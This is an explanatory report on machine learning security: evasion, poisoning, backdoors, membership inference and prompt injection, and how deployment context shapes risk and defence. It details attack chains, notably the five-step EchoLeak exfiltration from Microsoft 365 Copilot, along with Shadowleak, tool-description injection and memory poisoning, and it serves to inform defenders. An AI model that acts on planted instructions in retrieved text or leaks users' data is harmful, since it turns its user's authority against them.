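# Governing the security risks of machine learning systems: deployment context, social norms and accountability

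## What a machine learning security risk is

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as an email or an X-ray, into an output, such as a label, a score or a piece of text. A model is usually part of an ML system, which also includes data sources, ordinary software, tools, permissions and the people who work with it. A machine learning security risk is the chance that someone will deliberately turn such a system against its owners, its users or the people it affects, combined with the harm that would follow.

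The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Its roots date to 1988, and in 2004 two groups of researchers showed how to get junk mail past the simple statistical filters then in use. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently found an efficient way to fool image-recognition models. The usual reference for terminology is now *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), who counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

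A spam filter scores each incoming message and moves likely junk out of the inbox. Its operators keep retraining it on new mail, some of which comes from spammers.

A hospital triage system ranks scans by urgency so a radiologist sees the most likely emergencies first. It does not diagnose patients, but a scan it ranks too low may wait for hours.

An email assistant uses a large language model to read a person's mail, draft replies and send messages. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistant counts as an AI agent because it acts through tools as well as writing text.

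### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

A typical software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, such as an unchecked input or a wrongly set permission, which an engineer can find and correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, legal and government experts, explains that a model's weaknesses come from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm rather than from a single line of code, and that developers often cannot predict them before they have trained the whole model. Patching a model may require expensive retraining, and the retrained model may do worse on innocent inputs. Sometimes no patch is feasible. A fix for one copy of a model may not work on another, since some organisations update their models constantly and others tune a central model separately for many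 devices.

Flaws that nobody can patch also exist outside machine learning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have studied doctored images for more than a decade with little progress on resisting them, but it also gives examples of unpatchable flaws in conventional technology. One is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet and is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, the industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder and puts several layers of protection around the weak part. With machine learning, defenders have to start from an unpatchable flaw more often.

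Trained models also fail when nobody attacks them. A spam filter that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once, and its operators knew that when they deployed it. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), traces such accidental failures to outliers (inputs unlike anything in the training data) and to drift (a gradual change in the data that the model receives). Because these failures happen without an attack, a wrong output is weak evidence of one. They also mean that an attacker can often look for inputs the model already gets wrong instead of creating a fault.

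### The four families of attack

Security engineers traditionally classify harm by the property that an attacker breaks. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in plain terms how this applies to machine learning. An attack on integrity causes mistakes, an attack on confidentiality causes leaks, and an attack on availability stops the system from working. Four families of attack on ML systems break these properties in different ways.

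In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a trained model will get wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword a fraudulent message until the filter scores it as ordinary mail. Much of the research concerns changes to images that are too small for a person to notice, which researchers compute mathematically, often with full knowledge of the model. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial detector of phishing pages had been uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any mathematics.

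Poisoning means corrupting training data or a model component so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several attempts to distort what its spam filter learned, so that later malicious messages would get through. These attempts were possible because the filter was continually retrained, which is also what keeps it useful. A model can also be poisoned before it is bought. If a hospital buys a ready-made model, someone may already have tampered with it and left a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by the buyer.

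A confidentiality attack uses a model's outputs to learn about its training data, its parameters or its users. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on patient records from a study of a rare disease. Anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person probably has the disease. This method, called membership inference, works because training lowers a model's error on the examples in the training set, so unusually low error on a record suggests that the record was in that set.

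Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model acts against its user's wishes. For example, a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant handles their mail and includes instructions in the message. The assistant reads the message and forwards private correspondence to the stranger. Security specialists tend to compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database cannot execute anything a visitor types. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text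 from which it predicts the next piece, so existing countermeasures try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

Set against the three properties, with examples from the three systems, the families look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
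| Evasion | | A fraudulent message reaches the inbox | |
| Poisoning | Planted records help an attacker infer facts about the training set as a whole | The filter passes messages of the attacker's choosing | The filter discards so much legitimate mail that people stop using it |
| Confidentiality attack | An outsider learns that a patient's record was in the training set | | |
| Prompt injection | The assistant forwards private mail | The assistant gives its user a false summary of a message | Planted text sets the assistant a long, pointless task before it answers |

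The labels vary slightly between publications. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most of computer security writes "confidentiality". They also use "prompt injection" more widely, to include cases where the user types the hostile text, and add misuse as a fourth attacker's goal for systems that generate content, meaning that someone gets round the owner's restrictions on the system. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* treats prompt injection as an example of evasion, but it is distinctive enough to deserve its own family, above all because the user is usually the victim and a third party the attacker.

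### Threat models, risk and what remains

Whether these risks should worry a particular organisation depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly because they are the worst case. An attacker may have access to the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or only to the public interface. In the case of the email assistant, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. Attackers can also combine methods. *Threat Modeling for AI* describes how a conventional software flaw might let an intruder manipulate a model's inputs, making prompt injection possible.

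Risk puts a size on the threat. Vassilev and colleagues take it from NIST's wider guidance as a measure of how far a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. In its simplest arithmetical form, 

risk = likelihood × harm,

added up over the things that could go wrong. Take some invented figures. A company's spam filter lets through 1,000 harmful messages a year, and each costs $5 in wasted time. Its email assistant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of leaking something that would cost $500,000. Both risks come to $5,000 a year, and yet hardly anyone would treat them alike, since the company can budget for the first and might not survive the second. The product of the two numbers leaves open how much risk is tolerable. It also leaves open whose losses go into the sum. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of tolerance, on the ground that it depends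 heavily on the application.

The likelihood is the less reliable of the two numbers. Suppose testers find that 1 hostile message in 100 succeeds against the assistant. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Attackers also learn from their failures, so assuming independence tends to understate their chances. Recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

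A mitigation is any measure, technical or organisational, that lowers the likelihood or the harm of an attack. Musser and colleagues contrast it with remediation, which removes the underlying weakness, and they expect more mitigation and less remediation in machine learning. Mitigations often have drawbacks. Adversarial training, for instance, adds doctored examples with their correct labels to the training data, which makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on clean inputs. Mitigations also have a poor record. One research team bypassed 10 methods for detecting doctored inputs, and another later defeated 13 proposed defences with attacks tailored to them.

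Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and someone bears it whether or not anyone has decided who. David C wants risk owners to understand that prompt injection will remain a risk, and advises them to limit what the system can do, because no product will stop every attack. David C also advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Of these measures, only choosing not to use a language model removes the residual risk entirely.

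### Security and safety

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety is a system's property of avoiding unintended harm, which can occur without an adversary, while security is its resilience against deliberate attack. They give the example of a message garbled by noise on the line. To detect such errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes and compares. Deliberate tampering looks like almost the same problem, but a checksum doesn't protect against it because an attacker who alters the message can compute a new one. To guard against this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

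A hospital that tests its triage system on a sample of ordinary scans learns how often the system errs when nobody is trying to make it err. The measured error rate does not limit the errors that someone who chooses the inputs could cause.

In practice, attacks and accidental failures can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the triage system's rankings get steadily worse over a month. The hospital may have bought a new scanner whose images look slightly different, or someone may have tampered with the data used for retraining. The NCSC lists attack, unfamiliar inputs and drift as reasons why an error rate might jump, and warns that operators cannot rely on the model itself to detect the problem. A patient whose scan is wrongly placed at the bottom of the list is in the same danger whatever the cause. Leaks can also happen with or without an attacker. A model can memorise a credit card number from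 its training data and later reveal it when completing an innocent user's sentence, and a confidentiality attack exploits the same memorisation.

Each kind of failure can cause the other. An attacker can cause a crash by hijacking a self-driving car, and a propagandist can exploit a predictable bias. But preventing one kind does not necessarily prevent the other. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. The NIST taxonomy excludes accidental flaws, so a hospital could work through every attack in it and never consider the new scanner, which may well be more likely than an attack to harm its patients.

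### Who is involved, and who does what

Four roles recur. The provider develops a system and places it on the market. The deployer uses it under its own authority. The user operates it. The data subject is a person whom the system evaluates or whose data it handles, and who often did not choose the system. In the hospital these are the software company, the hospital, the radiologist and the patient. For the email assistant they might be a software company, an employer, an employee, and everyone who has written to that employee. One person can hold two roles, so an employee whose own emails the assistant processes is both a user and a data subject.

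Chandrasekaran and colleagues split the provider's work among an owner, a builder and a data collector. They also include adversaries and a regulator, and they count a hospital patient as an "end user". Calling the patient an end user obscures a difference that matters for security, because a radiologist can distrust a strange ranking of scans and open another scan, while the patient usually doesn't know the ranking exists.

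Discussions of AI security often conflate defence, governance and accountability. A defence changes what the system does. Governance determines which defences an organisation must have and who makes that decision. Accountability concerns who must answer afterwards to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "governance" more broadly, to mean balancing risks and benefits among the parties, with accountability as one part of it. But they too distinguish accountability for failures from assurance, which is confidence beforehand that a system meets its requirements.

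Suppose the email assistant must ask its user to approve every message to an outside address, and the employer forbids departments from switching this step off. The approval step is a defence, and the employer's rule is governance. A busy employee then approves a message that the assistant wrote because of a prompt injection, and a customer's medical letter goes to a stranger. Although the defence worked as designed and everyone followed the rule, it is still unclear whether the employee, the employer or the software company owes the customer an explanation.

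## Why a secure model does not make a secure system

The medical letter was misdirected because a language model acted on a stranger's text, the model had permission to read the customer's file and to send mail outside the company, and an employee approved the message. Only the first of these causes is a property of the model. Months of testing could have shown the software company how often its model acts on text that it should treat as data, but not how much harm one lapse could do, because that depends on what the employer connected the model to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue more generally that defences designed for systems that take in text and return text do not fully carry over once a model can fetch data and use tools.

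### Borrowed authority

A language model's failure to separate instructions from data may do little damage by itself. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence addressed to the model. If the model only produces a score, the candidate gains at most an undeserved interview. But if the system can also send email and edit the applicant database, the hidden sentence might let the candidate do those things too. According to David C, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

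Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. They call it the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

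The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. Hardy says that it became wrong when the engineers added the permission, so a test of the compiler before then would have correctly passed it. The compiler now held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which job. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give programs "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it, so that customers can pass on only the authority they have.

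The email assistant has the same problem. It holds its user's authority to read and send mail, and it takes in text from anyone who writes to that user. Hardy's colleagues could rewrite the compiler so that each request specified whose authority it relied on, but a language model gives programmers no way to specify this. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can still reduce the harm from confusion by limiting what the deputy is allowed to do, though it remains just as confusable.

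### Permissions that are harmless apart

An assistant can leak private mail only if it can both read the mail and send information out, for example by contacting outside websites. A reviewer who considers each permission separately might reasonably approve both, even though together they make a leak possible. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. A set of n permissions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 30 make 435, not counting groups of three or more.

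EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this can happen in a commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make it send internal data to that outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the chain, which ran through five points where one part of the system trusted another:

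1. A classifier screened incoming text for hostile instructions, and let through a message that resembled ordinary business correspondence.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search placed the outsider's message in the same input as internal documents.
3. The model acted on the message and wrote an answer that contained internal information and a reference to an outside address. A filter meant to remove such references missed it.
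4. The program that displayed the answer automatically fetched what the reference pointed to.
5. A browser rule allowed connections only to approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

A test of the model alone could have revealed part of the third failure. If the model had never acted on instructions in retrieved text, the chain would have stopped there, so the model was part of the problem. But employees often want an assistant to do what an email asks, and nothing in the model's answer shows that displaying it will send data to a stranger. The fourth and fifth failures were in ordinary software, which became dangerous when someone fed it the output of a model that outsiders could influence. Official records classify the flaw differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists it as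 command injection. A record from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), updated in November 2026, uses a broader category for faulty output "used by a downstream component", which describes the chain better.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, a month before it became public. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a chain was possible in a widely used product, but it provides little evidence of how often such chains cause losses. Its severity is also open to dispute. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

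The same paper describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT Deep Research, a research agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. The data left from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) listed another serious flaw rated 9.3, in Copilot for Word, but the entry gives too little detail to tell how similar the two are.

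### Safeguards that leak

Integration can create risks even in a system that takes no actions. One such risk is a side channel, which is a way to learn a secret from a system's incidental behaviour. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied the filters that developers put around a model, several of which exist to protect privacy. They asked how much more an attacker could learn from a model with its filters than from the model alone.

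One such filter removes duplicates from the training data. Developers use it because models are much more likely to memorise records that appear many times. But it also makes whether one record is kept depend on whether another is present. If an attacker plants a copy of someone's record with a wrong label, a filter that deletes all duplicates will remove the copy only if the original is there too. The attacker then finds out whether the person's record was in the data by checking whether the model has learned the wrong label.

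The researchers tested this attack on 250 targets from a standard collection of small photographs. They set it to make only 1 false identification for every 10,000 records that were not in the training set. With the filter, it correctly identified 98% of the records that were in it. Without the filter, earlier attacks identified between 2.6% and 6.3%, and the best of these also planted data. With a gentler filter, which kept one copy of each exact duplicate, the new attack identified 41%.

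The filter also undermined a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training process. For every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance, here 0.00001, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, leaving δ aside. Debenedetti and colleagues ran the duplicate filter and then a training method with a proven value of ε. Where the proof gave 1, 1.5 and 3, their attack showed that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. At 7.5, the multiplier is about 1,800.

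The proof was correct about the data that reached the training algorithm, but it assumed that only one example in that data would change. The team had planted 256 near-copies of one photograph, so adding or removing that photograph changed 256 of the examples left after filtering. A patient whose scan a hospital has collected needs a guarantee that covers the data before filtering.

Another experiment showed that a system can leak secrets its model was never trained on. Some language models come with a filter that stops them from repeating their training data word for word. The researchers gave an open model, GPT-Neo, such a filter and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list of forbidden text, without training the model on them. By observing which words the system would not produce, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of about 340,000 queries. They used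 the same idea on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, to work out that its training data ended in October 2021.

A filter can expose the people who use a system as well as those in its training data. To catch attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts, some services compare each new query with all users' earlier queries and reject close matches. An outsider can then submit an image, and a rejection suggests that someone has already submitted that image or a similar one. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, Debenedetti and colleagues sorted all 2,000 correctly. If several hospitals shared a triage service with this defence, someone with a copy of a patient's scan might be able to learn whether one of the hospitals had submitted it.

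These results come from conditions that favoured the attackers, who knew which filters the system used and in some cases could plant training data. The systems also had no defences against side channels. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in causes memorisation, which is worse than the side-channel leak. A hospital that stopped removing duplicates because of these results would probably make its patients' privacy worse.

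### Parts made by someone else

A purchased model may contain a backdoor, and even a clean model can change after purchase. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with the written arguments that engineers use to justify calling a system safe. These arguments traditionally assume that the configuration stays fixed after approval. If an employer tests its email assistant in March and the language model's supplier updates the model in April, the March results describe the old version. The employer may not know about the update. Changes to the assistant's instructions, search method or tools can also alter its behaviour while the model stays the same.

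An AI agent typically learns what a tool does from a plain-language description written by the tool's maker. Although written as documentation, this description is also input to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in these descriptions to extract private data. The agent cannot distinguish such descriptions from legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues report more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through one common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

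Data can introduce flaws into a system long after delivery, and tests done at purchase cannot find them. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a document that an agent reads today can corrupt those notes and change what it does weeks later on an unrelated task. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending the agent queries.

A system with many suppliers can carry a noticeable risk even if each supplier is reliable. If a system depends on 20 outside components, and each independently has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

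### What researchers have studied so far

Chu reviewed 116 papers on the security of AI agents, published between 2021 and April 2026, and sorted them on a grid. The grid divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance, and divides attacks into four groups by how long they take to show. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and attacks had been documented in three of those seven. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant in a model's training. Chu also traces every attack on the tool layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which closely resembles the problem of the compiler and the billing file.

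The survey includes a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This supports putting defences at several layers, but the theorem does not cover attacks like EchoLeak, which crossed several layers and could have been stopped by a better control at almost any of them. The survey's counts should also be read with caution, because Chu assigned all the papers to cells without a second reader. The search also left out most conference talks and vendors' advisories, so an empty cell may only mean that companies have not published what they do.

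Chu counts the tool layer among the most heavily studied, but a second review appears to find the opposite. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) selected 85 papers from 743 and found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defence. About 66% concerned what an agent takes in, and only 4.7% concerned what it does, such as misusing tools or running harmful code. Much of the disagreement arises because Hossain and colleagues classify prompt injection by where the hostile text enters, while Chu classifies it by which tools are then misused. Both reviews conclude that weaknesses spread between components and that researchers have paid too little attention to how this happens.

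### One chance in a hundred, repeated

Testers usually report how often an attack succeeds per attempt. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the actual chance can be higher or lower.

Suppose a certain attack message always works on 1 assistant in 100 and never works on the other 99. Testers who sampled many assistants would measure a success rate of 1%. An attacker who sent the message 100 times to one randomly chosen assistant would also have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the message never changes the result. If instead the message never works on half the assistants and works 2% of the time on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen assistant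 have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, if the success rate p varies between targets, the chance of at least one success in n attempts on a randomly chosen target is 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is the average over targets. This chance is never higher than it would be if every target had the average success rate and the attempts were independent.

Those calculations assume that the attacker keeps sending the same message. If what the attacker learns from the first 50 attempts doubles the success rate to 2% for the rest, the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is 78%. The attacker can do better still by practising on a private copy of the product and sending the victim only the version that works. Shadowleak succeeded in all of its researchers' repeated tests, so a success rate averaged over many clumsy attempts would have been a poor guide to how well it worked. Attackers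 can also reuse what they learn. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker who works out a duplicate filter's settings once can use them against every later model trained with the same filter.

Defenders can learn from failures too. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that a failed tool call could reveal them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the employer notices and blocks the attacker after 20, the overall chance of success is 18% instead of 63%. Blocking doesn't help against someone who practised elsewhere, so for a deployer facing a patient attacker, a figure that assumes independent attempts is more likely to be too low than too high.

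A provider with many customers has a different problem, because a single flaw can expose all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant. If each has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the provider should expect about 10 breaches, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If instead there is a 1% chance that the assistant contains a flaw that exposes everyone, the expected number is still 10, but the provider will see either none or 1,000. A support team that could cope with 10 breaches would be of little use against 1,000.

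### From failure to harm

A success rate counts a system's failures, but the people affected care about the consequences. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes first-order risks, which arise from choices in a system's conception, design and implementation and concern the ways it can fail, from second-order risks, which arise from the consequences of those failures when the system interacts with the world. For example, a triage system that ranks a scan wrongly because someone tampered with its training data has a first-order failure. The second-order harm is to the patient, who waits for hours with a bleeding brain. Radiologists may also stop trusting the system and lose time on every scan.

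The harm a failure causes depends on the setting. Tan and colleagues compare a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring system used for homework feedback with the same system used for national exams that decide which university a student can attend. Other factors they list are the scale of use, whether people can opt out, and how varied the environment is. A cleaning robot, for example, meets more varied conditions in a park than in a flat. Older checklists of software risk mostly ignored effects on people outside the project. In one with 64 entries, almost all concerned the project's success, and only 2 dealt with risks to users.

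The distinction helps assessors by linking each harm to a cause. If a system isn't vulnerable to a certain first-order failure, the assessor can drop the harms that would follow from it. This is a sensible way to shorten a long list, but it relies on a sound assessment of the first-order risks, one that covers the components together. For example, if a hospital filtered duplicates from its data before training a model with differential privacy at ε = 1, an assessor who looked only at the training might well be wrong to rule out leaks about individual patients.

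### Is safety a property of the model?

A general thesis lies behind these cases, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for their newsletter, states it in its title. They use "safety" broadly and are mainly concerned with misuse, where the attacker is the user. Their argument has roughly three premises:

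1. Whether an output does harm depends largely on facts outside it. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the page it links to.
2. The model usually lacks those facts, because a user with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. A model without those facts can prevent the misuse only by refusing all requests of that kind, most of which are innocent.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. They recommend, for example, countering phishing with email scanners and lists of known malicious links. They do not claim that testing or training models for safety is useless.

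The first premise has a long history in engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. In support of the second, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that safety systems often infer the context from the request itself, so an adversary can easily invent one. But this second premise was stronger when models only wrote text. An agent that builds the fake page, writes the email and collects the passwords has access to all the facts. An attacker can get around this by dividing the work between separate sessions, though that is less convenient.

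Narayanan and Kapoor accept two exceptions to the third premise. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to produce them. The benefits of refusing a whole category also sometimes outweigh the drawbacks, as when a developer blocks all nude images because the model has no information about who consented.

They also say that the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, which seems right because testers can measure how readily a model acts on planted text. But a version of the first premise still holds. In EchoLeak, the model's answer could leak data without a click only because the program displaying it fetched outside content.

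The most serious objection is that a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software goes with its weights, the numbers that make up the model, into every system that contains it. Researchers can measure this ability before any particular system exists. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was around 7 months ahead of the trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using such tests to decide which models need costly protection, including against theft, because a thief can often remove a model's safeguards with further training.

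*Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely, so nobody needs to steal them. Zhang and colleagues observe that the provider's refusal rules and usage logs do not go with the weights. In a direct reply to the essay, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) concludes that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

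A defender of the essay can reply that a capability does not cause harm by itself. Finding a flaw helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the attacker who wants to exploit it, and whether harm follows depends on who has access, what tools they have and how well their targets are protected. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The model remained just as capable, but far fewer people could use it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which shares Leveson's view, also accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real-world risk.

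Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how much danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. They judged that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. But that judgement predates Mythos Preview, so by their method someone should repeat the assessment with current models.

The reply works as long as someone controls the system around the model. It is also consistent with the essay's central claim, because testing a model cannot certify a system that the testers haven't seen. But a test that finds a dangerous capability is a good reason for caution about every system that will contain the model. This matters most for open weights. A developer deciding whether to publish them can test almost nothing but the model, because it cannot examine the systems that strangers will build. After publication, it also cannot restrict who uses the model.

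## How deployment context decides which defence is worth having

A company that deploys an email assistant can find out things that the model's developer cannot, such as who writes to its staff, what the assistant can send and how much harm a leaked email would do. These facts matter because every defence depends on assumptions about the attacker that may be true in one workplace but not in another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence because the threat model defines the conditions under which the defence should work. Without a threat model, a claim that a product is secure tends to be either impossible to test or trivial to refute.

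### Training and proof

Adversarial training, which adds doctored examples to the training data, helps when attackers make the kinds of changes the developers included. It takes more computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat, and it leaves the system at risk from any change the developers left out. For example, a filter trained to withstand faint noise in images may still let through a picture that a spammer has simply cropped.

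Certified robustness replaces examples with a proof. A classifier f has a certified radius R at an input x if

f(x + v) = f(x) for every change v with ‖v‖ < R

where ‖v‖ is the size of the change, for instance the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Inside that radius no attacker can alter the label, however much they know about the model. One common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If that label wins with probability p, and p is more than a half, the certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate carries a small chance of error.

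A radius of 1.16 is quite small. If the pixels of a greyscale scan run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 and turning two is a change of 1.41, so the certificate covers one flipped pixel but not two. If the change is spread evenly over a million pixels, the certificate covers about a thousandth of the brightness range in each. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by a single pixel, which people would barely notice, is a large change by any measure of this type. The method also has to run the model many times for each scan, and the noise reduces accuracy. A certificate also doesn't help if the original label was wrong.

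Differential privacy provably limits how much one training record can affect the result of training, and a smaller ε means a tighter limit. This limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. If the attacker wrongly labels a fraction a of the records outside the training set as members, they can correctly label at most a fraction e^ε × a + δ of the actual members, where δ is a small allowance in the guarantee. If they wrongly label 1 in 10,000 non-members, they can correctly identify at most about 0.03% of members when ε = 1 and about 18% when ε = 7.5.

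The guarantee assumes that each person contributes one record. Someone with k records gets roughly kε instead of ε, so a patient with 10 scans in a training set protected at ε = 1 has a guarantee of only ε = 10, which rules out nothing at that rate of false identifications. The hospital can fix this by treating all of a patient's scans as one record, but it then has to add more noise during training, which makes the model less accurate, usually most of all on rare conditions. Even a strong guarantee does not stop anyone from doctoring a new scan or protect a customer's file that an email assistant reads while it works.

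Developers also train language models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This lowers the success rate of prompt injections that resemble the training examples, but may also make the assistant less willing to follow legitimate requests in emails. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that the many attacks testers find may be one attack repeated. Google sells an assistant of this kind. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for its security team that injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

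Researchers who tailor an attack to a published defence have usually found the defence much weaker than its inventors reported. Without repeating the tests, a buyer can look for a warning sign that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever an outsider can, so such a result suggests that the more powerful test attack missed weaknesses it could have exploited.

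### Limits around the model

An input classifier screens text or images before they reach the model. It relies on hostile inputs looking different from innocent ones, and its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives 50,000 messages a year, 20 of them hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of the hostile ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 18 hostile messages and about 500 innocent ones. If it blocks every flagged message, employees lose those 500 innocent ones, and if a person reviews them instead, more than 96% of the messages that person checks will be innocent.

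Researchers at Google ran into this problem in 2026 when they searched the public web for prompt injections. Most of the text that matched known patterns was harmless, and much of it came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. They had to use a language model to judge the intent of each passage, and then have people check the results. A company whose staff write about security would have similar trouble with its mail.

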